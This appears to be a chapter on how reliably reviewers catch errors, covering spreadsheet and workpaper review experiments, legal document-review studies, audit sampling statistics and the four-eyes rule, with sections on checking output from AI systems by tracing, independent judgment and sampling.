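Checking a spreadsheet carefully takes time. The students in Panko's experiment needed about 45 minutes for a spreadsheet with some 20 different formulas, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), and they did worse on the longer formulas. Galletta's students found more errors on paper than on a screen, but took longer on paper. Many people just look a spreadsheet over to see if the results seem reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, found no evidence that this cuts errors substantially or catches the most serious ones.

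Software companies often inspect code in teams, using a method that Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. They limit each session to about 100 statements and two hours because people find fewer errors in longer sessions. Even so, a team usually finds only 60% to 80% of the errors in one round, and *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) estimates that one person working alone would find 20% to 40%.

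### How well the results apply to real reviews

Most of these experiments are between 10 and 30 years old. Many used students, and the rest used professionals who had agreed to take part. The files were short, and many concerned made-up companies. A real reviewer knows the client, can question the preparer and may come back to the file the next day, all of which should help.

On the other hand, participants in the spreadsheet experiments knew they were supposed to find errors, while a manager with 12 other files to review may hope not to find any. *Inappropriate Audit Partner Behavior* (1996) surveyed senior managers and partners at accounting firms, and about a quarter had seen at least one case of inadequate workpaper review.

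Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) tested this by having students look for errors that other students had accidentally made while building spreadsheets. The reviewers' success rates were comparable to those in studies with planted errors.

Software, however, did much better on planted errors than on accidental ones. In an earlier study that Aurigemma and Panko describe, the best checking program caught 84% of the planted errors. The two programs that Aurigemma and Panko tried on 97 of the students' accidental errors were almost useless. These were different programs, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, planted errors look risky as a way to test software, though they seem reasonable for testing people.

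The share of errors found ranged from about one in eight for Carrasco's students to 72% for Bishop and McDaid's professionals, which is too wide a range to say that reviewers find half of all errors. None of the groups came close to finding every error, even though the files were small and the participants had time to look. A partner who reads a long analysis once should expect to miss some errors.

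### Reviewing an AI system's analysis

Tracing figures to evidence works for an AI draft because it doesn't depend on who prepared it. If a workpaper lists an invoice for $12,000, the reviewer can open the invoice and see whether the amount is right. The reviewer has to open the original, not an extract or summary that the AI system produced. In Carrasco's valuation error, the preparer signed off a test that nobody had done, which is a good reason not to rely on a workpaper's account of the work, whether a junior or an AI system wrote it.

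Reperformance also carries over, though Asare and McDaniel caution that doing more of it does not guarantee finding more. It probably works best where the reviewer can reach an answer independently. The order and slant of a draft can influence even experienced readers, so a reviewer could work out a rough answer from the source documents before reading the AI system's conclusion. For a tax memo, that might mean reading the main statute and one or two leading cases first.

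A draft's appearance is much less useful. Typos and missing references in a junior's memo may be signs of haste, but Agoglia and colleagues found that reviewers can miss weak documentation even when a person wrote it. An AI system can produce a tidy memo whether or not the analysis is right, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from how polished it looks.

Reviewers who knew the preparer had an advantage on complex work. That advantage doesn't carry over to a new AI tool's output either, because the reviewer doesn't yet know how the tool tends to work.

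A slanted memo may be easier to deal with when an AI system wrote it, because the reviewer can get a memo arguing the opposite case within minutes. The second memo would help with the problem Barrick and colleagues found, where supervisors were drawn to the answer the client wanted. It won't reliably reveal omissions, since the system may leave the same authority out of both memos.

Using AI could also change how reviewers behave. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, seniors who were likely to work with Sam again expected to benefit more from coaching Sam, and those who expected more benefit tended to write more helpful notes. A reviewer who has no junior to teach may just correct the draft. Juniors who no longer prepare workpapers will also get less practice, which was Carrasco's concern when firms sent basic audit work to service centers.

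## Reviewing large sets of documents

In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents that bear on the dispute, a process called *discovery*. A document that falls within a request is *responsive*. Traditionally, lawyers read every document and decide whether it is responsive. Researchers can measure how consistent these decisions are by having a second group read the same documents and counting how often the two groups differ.

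### How the review works

In *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, Barnett and Godjevac describe a review that a company set up to choose among five providers of review lawyers. All five reviewed the same emails and files, and the company also had two law firms' decisions on them. Each of the seven groups had 6 to 17 lawyers. They received about three hours of training on the case and a binder containing the formal complaint, a list of acronyms and a *review protocol*, the written rules for deciding what counts as responsive.

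The lawyers worked in batches of about 100 documents and kept each email and its attachments together as a *family*. They marked whether each family was responsive, which issues it concerned and whether it was especially important. They also marked whether it was *privileged*, which usually means it contains confidential legal advice and can be withheld. Each group then ran its usual quality checks, in which a second reviewer typically rechecks some of the decisions.

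Documents wrongly marked responsive get more scrutiny than those wrongly marked non-responsive. Barnett and Godjevac explain that documents marked responsive usually get another look, for example to check for privilege, so someone may notice one that doesn't belong. Documents marked non-responsive usually aren't examined again unless the team samples or re-reviews them. A wrongly excluded email is therefore easy to miss, much like an omission in a brief, although the email is still in the collection.

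These reviews can be enormous. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009) studied one that the US Department of Justice required when the phone company Verizon bought its rival MCI. Working 16 hours a day, seven days a week, 225 lawyers took about four months to review 1.6 million items, of which they handed over 176,440. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document.

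### How often reviewers agree

About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers went through a random sample of 5,000 of the Verizon documents without seeing the original decisions. Two companies also ran their software on nearly the whole collection. The table compares the results with those of the original review. The last row shows what the results would be if someone marked every document non-responsive.

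| | Agreement with the original review | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 75.6% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Team B | 72.0% | 53.9% | 18.3% |
| System C | 83.2% | 45.8% | 27.1% |
| System D | 83.6% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Everything marked non-responsive | about 90% | 0% | – |

Roitblat and colleagues concluded that software could reasonably replace human reviewers, since both systems agreed with the original review more often than the human teams did. But the original lawyers marked only about 10% of the documents responsive, so a reviewer who marked none responsive would have agreed with them more often than either team or either system did. By recall and precision, the systems found about as many of the responsive documents as the teams did, with fewer false alarms. One of the systems had learned partly from the two teams' decisions, so the comparison wasn't fully independent.

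The original review is also a doubtful standard for judging accuracy, because the 225 people who did it probably disagreed with each other, as Teams A and B did. The two teams agreed on only 70% of the sample. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer and co-author of the study, settled the 1,487 documents on which they differed.

In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) recalculated the results using Oot's decisions as the gold standard. Team A's recall rose from 49% to 77%, and Team B's from 54% to 84%, although neither team had changed any decisions. The new standard overstates their recall because Oot didn't look at the documents on which the teams agreed, so any mistakes they shared counted as correct.

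By the same standard, the original review found 216 of the 955 responsive documents in the sample, or 23%. The original lawyers may have read the request more narrowly. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the review Verizon paid $13.6 million for was good.

All seven groups in Barnett and Godjevac's data agreed on 43% of the 12,130 families, but most of these were families that every group marked not responsive. At least one group marked 7,960 families responsive, and all seven did so for only 1,063 of these, or 13%. Any two groups agreed on 75% of the families on average, much like the teams in the Verizon study. The most selective group marked 23% of the families responsive and the least selective 54%. The company couldn't decide which group had done best, and it didn't trust either law firm's decisions enough to use them as the answer key.

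### Lawyers compared with software

In *technology-assisted review*, people judge some of the documents and software uses their decisions to sort or rank the rest. Grossman and Cormack tested it with data from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research event run by a US government agency. The organizers gave teams 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and seven mock requests for documents. One was for anything about destroying documents, and another was for anything about fantasy football or gambling on football.

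Cormack's own team, from the University of Waterloo, worked on four of the requests:

1. Team members searched for likely documents and judged about 12,500 of them, taking 22 seconds each on average.
2. They used these judgments to train a program that Cormack's group had developed for filtering spam. It scored every document by how likely it was to be responsive.
3. They judged documents in order of score, starting from the top. They looked at about 50,000, at 3 seconds each, and the program kept learning from their answers.
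4. They estimated how many responsive documents remained and decided where to stop.

The whole job took 118 hours, or about 30 hours per request. People looked at every document the team submitted, but for the average request they read less than 2% of the collection.

To score the teams, the organizers had law students or professional review lawyers mark a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. The teams could appeal any decision they disagreed with, and a senior lawyer ruled on the appeals. Those rulings and the decisions nobody appealed became the gold standard. Grossman and Cormack also scored the students and professionals against it, and estimated how well they would have done on the whole collection.

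They summarized each result with *F1*, an average of recall and precision that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, 40% recall and 60% precision give an F1 of 48%. The table compares people who read every document with the two technology-assisted teams that Grossman and Cormack selected, Waterloo and a company called H5, which handled the request about destroying documents.

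| Request | Who read the sample | Recall: people / assisted | Precision: people / assisted | F1: people / assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Students | 76% / 78% | 5% / 91% | 10% / 84% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Students | 80% / 67% | 27% / 88% | 40% / 76% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25% / 87% | 13% / 69% | 17% / 77% |
| Destroying documents | Professionals | 37% / 76% | 26% / 84% | 30% / 80% |
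| Football | Professionals | 79% / 76% | 89% / 91% | 84% / 83% |
| Average | | 59% / 77% | 32% / 85% | 36% / 80% |

The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall is not statistically significant, because the people did about as well as the software on three of the requests and much worse on the other two. Their recall was almost the same on the football request. Perhaps most people can recognize an email about football, but recognizing one about a financial forecast takes some knowledge of the business.

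The manual reviewers received more detailed guidance than the teams, and their sample contained a higher share of responsive documents than the full collection. People tend to miss more when what they are looking for is rare, so the reviewers might have done even worse on all 836,165 documents.

### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Checking can fix disagreements caused by a reviewer's mistake, but even a better reviewer won't help much if the documents are ambiguous. Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 documents that professional reviewers had wrongly rejected for the requests about football and document destruction, and judged that 65% of the rejections were plain mistakes. For example, reviewers rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m.

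Another 31% were wrong only under the senior lawyer's reading of the request. For instance, the senior lawyer counted automatic warnings that a mailbox was nearly full as covered by the request, because they included an instruction to delete messages. Only 4% were open to reasonable disagreement.

Grossman and Cormack's *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012) extended this to all seven requests and both kinds of mistake. The senior lawyers had overturned 2,652 of the first reviewers' decisions, or 89% of those appealed. Grossman and Cormack took up to 50 overturned decisions of each kind for each request, about 620 in all. One of the two researchers read each document alongside the request and the senior lawyer's written guidelines, and classified it as clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable.

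They had expected most of the documents to be arguable, but only about 5% were. Nearly 90% were clear and the senior lawyer had got them right, and about 5% were clear but the senior lawyer had got them wrong.

They also ran a small game to show that people can disagree even when a question has a right answer. Eleven well-known people in the field were asked which of 25 drawings of the letter T were taller than they were wide. Measuring the letters would have given the right answer every time, but the players' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, and some pairs of players agreed on only 12% of the letters.

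There are two reasons to doubt the 90% figure. Neither researcher was independent, since Cormack had competed at TREC and Grossman had been the senior lawyer for the document-destruction request. Grossman also wrote the rules but did not always apply them consistently. Cormack questioned ten of Grossman's rulings on that request, and when Grossman judged those documents again without seeing the earlier rulings, only five answers stayed the same. These were the ten most doubtful of 100 documents, so Grossman was probably much more consistent on the rest.

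The result also depends on written guidelines. The mailbox warnings count as mistakes only because a senior lawyer had decided that such messages were responsive. Without that decision, rejecting them would have been a reasonable difference of opinion. Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for a technology company, argue that responsiveness is a matter of degree and that each group sets a different threshold. This fits their data, because random errors alone would be unlikely to lead one group to accept 23% of the families and another 54%.

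Both explanations are probably right, but for different reviews. If a senior lawyer has decided the borderline cases in writing, most of the remaining disagreement between reviewers may be error. Otherwise, reviewers have to decide those cases themselves, and rechecking their work will mostly show that the second reviewer decided them differently.

### The dispute over the 2009 results

In 2012, a federal court in New York became the first to approve technology-assisted review, relying heavily on the Verizon and TREC studies. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues argue in *Humans Against the Machines* (2020) that courts and lawyers have read too much into these studies. They are lawyers and consultants who use such software in almost all their own cases, so they don't object to the software itself.

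In the TREC comparison, people on the Waterloo and H5 teams also read documents and threw out the software's mistakes, which raised the teams' precision. The comparison was therefore not between people and software, and nobody can tell from the results how much of the 85% came from the software and how much from the people using it.

Keeling and colleagues also object that Grossman and Cormack compared the manual reviewers with only the two best of eleven teams. Across all 24 sets of results that the teams submitted, average recall was 41%, compared with 59% for the manual reviewers. Excluding results for the two requests that have no manual figures raises the teams' average to about 49%, which is still lower. On average, though, the teams still had higher precision than the manual reviewers.

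The appeals were also one-sided, because only the teams could appeal and the manual reviewers could not defend their decisions. The information scientist William Webber, whose reanalysis Keeling and colleagues cite, found that some successful appeals counted up to 150 times as much as others when the organizers scaled up from the sample. Without the scaling, the students' precision on one request is 41% instead of 5%.

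Their objection that volunteer law students are a poor stand-in for working lawyers is weaker. The students found 76% and 80% of the responsive documents on their two requests, and the lowest recall figures, 25% and 37%, came from professional reviewers.

Grossman and Cormack can reply that they set out to show only that technology-assisted review *can* beat reading every document, so it made sense to pick the best teams. They stated this choice openly. Keeling and colleagues accept that the study doesn't claim more than this, and direct much of their criticism at people who cite it as if it did.

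Keeling and colleagues also presented their own evidence from a real case with more than 10 million documents. Software selected the documents likely to be responsive, and lawyers then read them and removed any they thought did not belong. Experts checked a sample of 1,602 documents. In their 2020 article, Keeling and colleagues reported that the lawyers had raised precision to 96.4%, but gave the experts' verdicts only on the documents the lawyers had removed.

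Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, challenged the calculation. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021), in a reply also titled *Humans Against the Machines*, admitted the error and published the missing numbers:

| | Experts: responsive | Experts: not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers kept | 1,190 | 194 | 1,384 |
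| Lawyers removed | 57 | 161 | 218 |
| Total | 1,247 | 355 | 1,602 |

The lawyers' reading of the software's selections raised precision from 78% to 86% and lowered recall from 75% to about 72%. Grossman and Cormack had already made the general point that screening such selections by hand raises precision but lowers recall.

The table also shows how well the lawyers checked the software's selections. The software wrongly included 355 documents in the sample, and the lawyers caught 161 of them (45%). They removed 218 documents in all, and 74% of those removals were correct. The 45% detection rate is close to what audit researchers find with planted errors, although these errors were real ones from a live case.

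Whether the trade is worth it depends on which side of the case you are on. The lawyers removed almost three irrelevant documents for each responsive one they lost. Keeling and colleagues stress that, in a case of this size, this kept hundreds of thousands of irrelevant and possibly sensitive documents from going to the other side. The other side would probably rather have received the responsive documents that were lost. Keeling and colleagues add that the final handover had an estimated recall of 93%, partly because it included attachments and related emails that the software had scored too low to select.

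### A second look at doubtful decisions

Lawyers could reduce mistakes by having two people read every document and a third settle the disagreements, but this is expensive. If the first two readers disagree on a quarter of 100,000 documents, it takes 125,000 extra readings. In 2017, Cormack and Grossman tested a cheaper method in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, using software to pick out which decisions to check again.

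The software learns from the reviewer's decisions and ranks the documents by how likely they are to be responsive. At some point down the ranking, responsive documents become much rarer. The software treats everything above that point as responsive and everything below it as non-responsive. Where the reviewer disagrees, someone judges the document again, and that decision is final. If they disagree on 6,000 documents, the check takes 6,000 extra readings.

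Cormack and Grossman studied the work of Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, who had reviewed 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration to decide which ones to make public. More than two years later, Christman judged 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier decisions. He changed his decision on 901, and judged those a third time to settle them. The sample doesn't represent the whole collection, so this isn't Christman's overall error rate, but it shows that one expert can disagree with himself quite often.

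They then simulated what would have happened if Christman had used the software from the start. They found he could have matched his own recall with better precision while reading far fewer emails. In a second test, on an older TREC collection, the method had higher recall and precision than either of two professional assessors.

Both tests were simulations that reused decisions people had already made, and in the archive test Christman was also the final judge of his own work. If a reviewer misunderstands the request and makes the same mistake every time, the software will learn the mistake and won't flag those documents for a second look. The method is better suited to catching lapses of attention, which seem to have caused most of the professionals' errors on the football and document-destruction requests.

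### When an AI system does the reading

The software in these studies is older than today's language models, so its error rates are weak evidence of theirs, but the methods for measuring error rates still apply. If a law firm has a language model mark a million emails as responsive or not, experts can judge a sample of the emails marked each way and estimate how many the model wrongly included and how many it missed. These methods also work for other tasks that sort a fixed set of items into fixed categories, such as marking which of a company's contracts the other party can cancel if the company is sold.

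The experts should make their decisions without seeing the model's. Barnett and Godjevac quote a warning from research on medical coding that reviewers are more likely to approve a decision than to have made it themselves. A lawyer who sees "non-responsive" next to an email and has no strong objection may well agree, and the firm would then overestimate the model's accuracy.

Written guidelines probably matter at least as much for a model as for people. Roitblat and colleagues point out that software tends to be consistent where people vary. If the protocol doesn't cover automatic mailbox warnings, 225 lawyers will accept some and reject others, while a model may reject them all. A consistent mistake is easier to spot in a sample and easier to correct with one new instruction. But if nobody checks the rejected documents, it affects every such email in the collection.

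A firm also shouldn't count on lawyers to catch the model's wrong selections by reading through them. In the only case here with figures on this, the lawyers left in more than half of the documents that didn't belong. And if they read only the selections, they can't recover anything the model rejected.

Much of this stops working when the firm asks the model for a memo on what the emails show. As with a brief, there is no fixed list of what the memo should cite, so the firm has no pile of rejected emails to sample. The firm could recover some of these checks by having the model first mark every email as relevant or not to the memo's question, then write the memo from the relevant ones. People can test the marking, but a lawyer would still have to judge whether the memo used the emails properly.

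## Checking a sample instead of everything

Suppose a company made 8,000 payments last year and each one needed a manager's approval. An auditor can look at a few dozen and draw a conclusion about all of them, which is called *audit sampling*. Auditors of US public companies follow the PCAOB's AS 2315. Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the British edition, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). The IAASB (2026), the international board that writes ISA 530, proposed changes to three related standards in August but not to ISA 530.

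### The steps of an audit sample

1. Define the population and the error. Here the population is all 8,000 payments, and an error is a payment without a manager's approval. The population has to be able to contain the error, so an auditor looking for unrecorded sales samples shipping documents instead of recorded sales.
2. Set the *tolerable rate*, the highest error rate at which the auditor would still rely on the approvals. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less if the auditor plans to rely on them heavily, and 10% or more if other tests support the same conclusion.
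3. Choose the sample size. A lower tolerable rate requires a larger sample, and so does a higher expected error rate. The size of the population makes almost no difference unless it is very small.
4. Select the items so that every payment has a chance of selection, for example with random numbers.
5. Examine each item. If the paperwork for a payment has disappeared and no other test will do, the auditor counts it as an error and doesn't swap it for an easier one.
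6. Project the result to the population. If 2 of 60 payments lack approval, the best estimate for all 8,000 is 3.3%. For amounts of money, the auditor scales up. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor tests every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatements, which projects to $60,000.
7. Decide whether the projected error is far enough below the tolerable level to allow for bad luck in the draw.

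The bad luck in step 7 is *sampling risk*, the chance that a sample misleads because it does not resemble the population. A sample that looks worse than the population leads to unnecessary work, but one that looks better is more dangerous because the auditor may accept accounts that are seriously wrong.

### What a clean sample shows

If 5% of the payments lack approval, a randomly chosen payment has a 95% chance of being approved. The chance that 60 randomly chosen payments are all approved is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. An auditor who finds no unapproved payments in a random sample of 60 can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all the payments lack approval.

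To get a general rule, call the error rate *p* and the sample size *n*, and find the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of items checked. Sixty clean items support a claim that the error rate is under 5%. Supporting a claim of under 1% takes about 300, and under 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the sample contains errors, a larger number replaces the 3.

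| Errors found | Number to divide by n | Upper limit, 60 items | Upper limit, 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 10.5% | 2.1% |

Under PCAOB guidance, an auditor who can tolerate an error rate of 5% may accept a sample of 60 with no errors but should probably not accept one with two. This can look too strict, since two in 60 is only 3.3%, but the table shows that the true rate could easily be 10%, twice the tolerable rate.

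### Sampling by value

When the question is whether a total is right, large items matter more than small ones. *Monetary-unit sampling* deals with this by treating every dollar as a separate item. Suppose customers owe a company $10 million according to its books, and the auditor can tolerate a misstatement of $500,000, or 5%. The auditor uses the same factor of 3:

interval = $500,000 ÷ 3 = about $166,667

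sample size = $10,000,000 ÷ $166,667 = 60

The auditor lists the invoices with a running total and picks a random starting point in the first interval, such as dollar number 50,000. The next picks are dollars 216,667 and 383,333, and so on through the list. The auditor tests the whole invoice containing each selected dollar. An invoice for $166,667 or more is certain to be selected, and one for $1,667 has a 1% chance.

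If all 60 picks are fine, the upper limit on the overstatement is three intervals, or $500,000. If one invoice recorded at $20,000 should have been $15,000, the $5,000 error is 25% of the recorded amount. Because the invoice represents a whole interval, the auditor projects an error of 25% of $166,667, or $41,667. This projection is far below $500,000, but the upper limit rises to about $570,000. The auditor planned a sample that was just large enough if it contained no errors, so even one modest error means more work.

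The method is much weaker at finding amounts that are too low. If a customer owes $100,000 and the books show $10,000, the invoice is a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be. An invoice missing from the books can't be selected at all.

### Estimating what a search missed

To estimate how many responsive documents a search missed, lawyers read a random sample of the documents it discarded. The share that turns out to be responsive is called *elusion*.

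Suppose a team discards 100,000 documents and keeps 4,000, all responsive. A lawyer reads 1,500 of the discarded documents and finds 15 responsive ones, so elusion is 1% and the team missed about 1,000. Recall is then 4,000 ÷ 5,000, or 80%. Given sampling risk, the team could plausibly have missed from about 560 to 1,650 documents, which puts recall between 71% and 88%.

An elusion rate as low as 1% means little by itself. If the team had found only 250 responsive documents and missed the same 1,000, elusion would still be 1%, but recall would be 20%. Grossman and Cormack point out that even a reviewer who discards everything achieves elusion of 1% if only 1% of the documents are responsive.

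Even a sample with no errors can leave many responsive documents undetected. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a sample of 1,600 discarded documents contains no responsive ones, the upper limit on the share of responsive documents in the whole discard pile is 0.23%. (The rule of 3 gives 0.19%. Their figure is higher because it comes from a two-sided range, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end.) That limit is 230 documents in a pile of 100,000, but 23,000 in a pile of 10 million, which could be more than the team found.

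The sample also has to cover everything the team discarded. Lawyers often use keywords to shrink a collection before they or their software review it. In *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2018) complain that quality checks too often ignore the documents lost at that stage. If the keywords, the software and the human reviewers each keep 85% of the responsive documents that reach them, the team finds only 61% of all the responsive documents (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

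### When the checker misses errors

The elusion calculation assumed that the lawyer recognized every responsive document in the sample. If the lawyer recognized only 70% of them, the sample contained about 21 responsive documents instead of the 15 found. The team would then have missed about 1,430 documents instead of 1,000, and recall would be about 74% instead of 80%.

This is *nonsampling risk*, the chance that the reviewer misses or misjudges an error in an item they examined. A larger sample doesn't reduce it. If the same lawyer read all 100,000 discarded documents, there would be no sampling risk, but the lawyer would still find only about 1,000 of the 1,430.

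A reviewer's detection rate can go straight into the rule for clean samples:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (sample size × detection rate)

In the planted-error experiments, reviewers of workpapers rarely found more than half of the errors. If a reviewer catches half, a sample of 60 items with no errors found supports only an error rate under 10%, and it would take 120 such items to support a rate under 5%. If the reviewer never recognizes a certain kind of error, such as a subtle misreading of a contract, no sample is large enough to rule it out.

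An independent checker helps because people who share the original team's misunderstanding of a request will approve its mistakes. Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing three random samples: 400 documents the team selected, 400 its reviewers rejected and 1,600 the software rejected. An independent reviewer then judges all 2,400 without knowing which group each came from. The team can also look at what kinds of documents it missed, since missing 50 near-copies of an email it already has is much less serious than missing one unique email that decides the case.

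### What audit firms do

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national sampling experts at the Big Four accounting firms and two other international firms. When planning tests of a company's controls, such as payment approvals, the firms generally assumed they would find no errors, and their policies implied samples of 22 to 59 items. Finding no errors in 22 items gives 90% confidence that the error rate is under 10%, while finding none in 59 gives 95% confidence that it is under 5%. A test that found no errors could therefore support quite different conclusions at different firms.

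The firms also disagreed about what to do after finding an error. Two said the auditor could double the sample and still rely on the control if no more errors appeared. Another usually didn't extend the sample, because it expected to find more errors. Doubling the sample makes a bad control more likely to pass. If exactly 10% of payments lack approval, a sample of 22 will contain no errors about 10% of the time. Allowing another 22 after a single error raises the chance of passing to about 12%.

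Five of the six firms allowed *haphazard* selection for control tests, which means picking items without a system or random numbers. People who try to choose at random may still avoid items that are hard to find or favor ones that catch their eye. Only one of the five required a larger sample to compensate. The risk is hard to justify when any spreadsheet program can generate random numbers.

Auditors seem to have the most trouble with projection. All six firms generally required it, but one expert said that teams sometimes skip it when the error in the sample looks small. In the PCAOB's example, the $3,000 error is well below a tolerable misstatement of, say, $50,000, but the projected error of $60,000 exceeds it. Another expert said that "most auditors cannot manually recalculate the projection".

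The method used to estimate the account's total error can also change the result. Suppose the 50 items in that sample add up to $100,000 and the whole account to $1.5 million. The error is 3% of the sample's value, and 3% of the account is $45,000. But the error averages $60 per item, and $60 multiplied by the account's 1,000 items is $60,000. If the limit is $50,000, the account passes by the first method and fails by the second. One firm calculated both estimates and used the larger.

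Auditors can avoid projecting an error in a sample onto the whole population by calling it an *anomaly*, or one-off. FRC rules allow this only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and auditors must first do extra work to show that the error doesn't affect other items. Christensen and colleagues found that one firm banned the practice. At another, auditors called errors anomalies in fewer than half of the tests that used sampling, and did not have to consult anyone outside the team.

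More recently, British inspectors found weaknesses in how auditors choose sample sizes. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023) compared the methods of seven large firms and examined files from eight audits. It found no significant deficiencies in the methods, but audit teams often reduced their samples because they believed other work had already provided assurance, usually without explaining why. Some tested too few items to reach a conclusion.

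These reductions can be large. The FRC lists the confidence that firms typically require from all their evidence combined. The last column shows how many clean items an auditor would need to support "under 5%" if the sample were the only evidence.

| Risk of serious error | Confidence required | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 90–95% | 45–59 |
| High | 80–90% | 32–45 |
| Medium | 70% | 24 |
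| Low | 33–50% | 8–14 |

If 5% of the items are wrong, a sample of 8 will contain no wrong items about two times out of three. A sample that small may be reasonable when other evidence is strong, but a team that overestimates its other evidence can end up with very little evidence overall.

The FRC also makes the common mistake of describing 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the account is not seriously wrong. The 95% is the chance that the test catches an account that is seriously wrong. Suppose 90 out of 100 accounts are seriously wrong. The test will pass 4 or 5 of them along with the 10 good ones, so almost a third of the accounts that pass are seriously wrong. How much a clean sample proves depends partly on how reliable the work was likely to be before the test.

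ICAS's *FRC's thematic review of audit sampling* reports that the Scottish accountancy body's own inspectors regularly find smaller firms capping their samples at a fixed maximum. If the calculation calls for 60 items and the firm stops at 25, a clean result supports only the conclusion that the error rate is under 12%.

### Sampling an AI system's work

Sampling works well when one AI system does the same task thousands of times. Suppose a company has a model extract the renewal date from 20,000 contracts. Each date is right or wrong, a reviewer can check it against the contract, and the company has a complete list of the contracts. The reviewer should sample from that list, not from the list of extracted dates, in case the model skipped some contracts. If the reviewer properly checks 300 random contracts and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%.

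However, 1% of 20,000 is 200 contracts, and a reviewer can't tell from the sample which ones they are. This matters less to an auditor, who gives an opinion on a total and can tolerate some small errors in it. A company that only wants to know roughly how many contracts renew next year can tolerate them too. But if a company uses each date to decide when to cancel a contract, any of the 200 errors could commit it to another five years of payments.

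Sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious errors. If a brief has 40 citations and one is false, a partner who checks 10 at random has a 25% chance of finding it. With two false citations, the chance of finding at least one is only 44%. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false citation, the partner would have to check 38 of the 40.

Even a large sample can miss rare, serious errors. If a model makes a disastrous mistake in an average of one contract per 1,000, a sample of 300 will contain no such mistake 74% of the time. A reviewer can improve the odds of finding one by checking the contracts most likely to contain serious errors, such as the largest or those with unusual wording. But those contracts aren't typical, so the reviewer can't project the results to the rest.

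AI errors may also cluster. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 contracts use one supplier's unusual template, and the model misreads all of them. The overall error rate is only 1%, but the model is useless for that supplier. A random sample of 300 would include about three of these contracts on average, but about 5% of the time it would include none. If the company knows about the template in advance, it can sample those contracts separately.

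One error from a cluster can lead a reviewer to the others if the reviewer works out what caused it. ISA 530 suggests that when errors share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, the auditor may identify every item with that feature and test those items too. Here the reviewer could use a single mistake to find all 200 contracts. It would be unwise to dismiss the mistake as an anomaly, because a model that misreads a template once may well misread it every time.

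Clusters cause more trouble when the reviewer samples in batches. It is convenient to pick 10 contracts and check 30 extracted terms in each, but this isn't as good as checking 300 terms from different contracts. If the model misunderstood a contract, several of its answers may be wrong for the same reason. Statisticians adjust for this with a standard formula:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

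Here *m* is the number of items per batch and *r* measures how alike the items in a batch are, from 0 (no more alike than items from different batches) to 1 (all correct or all wrong). With 300 items in batches of 30 and *r* = 0.2, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 6.8, or about 44. If the reviewer finds no errors, the result then supports an error rate of under roughly 7%, instead of under 1%. If *r* is 1, the reviewer has in effect checked only 10 items.

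A sample also goes out of date when the system changes. The PCAOB recommends selecting items from the whole period under audit, because a control that worked in March may have stopped working by October. If a company checks 300 dates in March and the vendor replaces the model in June, the clean result applies to a system the company no longer uses. New instructions to the model or a new type of contract can also make the sample out of date.

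The company could keep a set of contracts with known answers and rerun it after each change. This takes little work but tests the new version only on those contracts, so the company should also sample new work. A small sample can reveal a large decline. If the error rate jumps to 10%, 30 random items have a 96% chance of including at least one error, though the reviewer still has to notice it. To show that the rate is again below 1%, the company would need another 300 clean items. If the vendor changes the model every month, the company may have to check 300 items a month to keep making that claim.

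## Requiring a second person's approval

A sample can show roughly how many payments went wrong, but only after the money has gone. When a single mistake could be very expensive and impossible to undo, banks have a second person approve the action before it takes effect. This is the *four-eyes rule*. Banks also call it *maker-checker*, because one employee (the maker) enters the payment and another (the checker) approves it.

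### How the rule works

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended in 1997 that supervisors check whether a new bank will follow the four-eyes rule. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) quotes the committee's broad definition of the rule, which includes splitting up functions, cross-checking and requiring two signatures.

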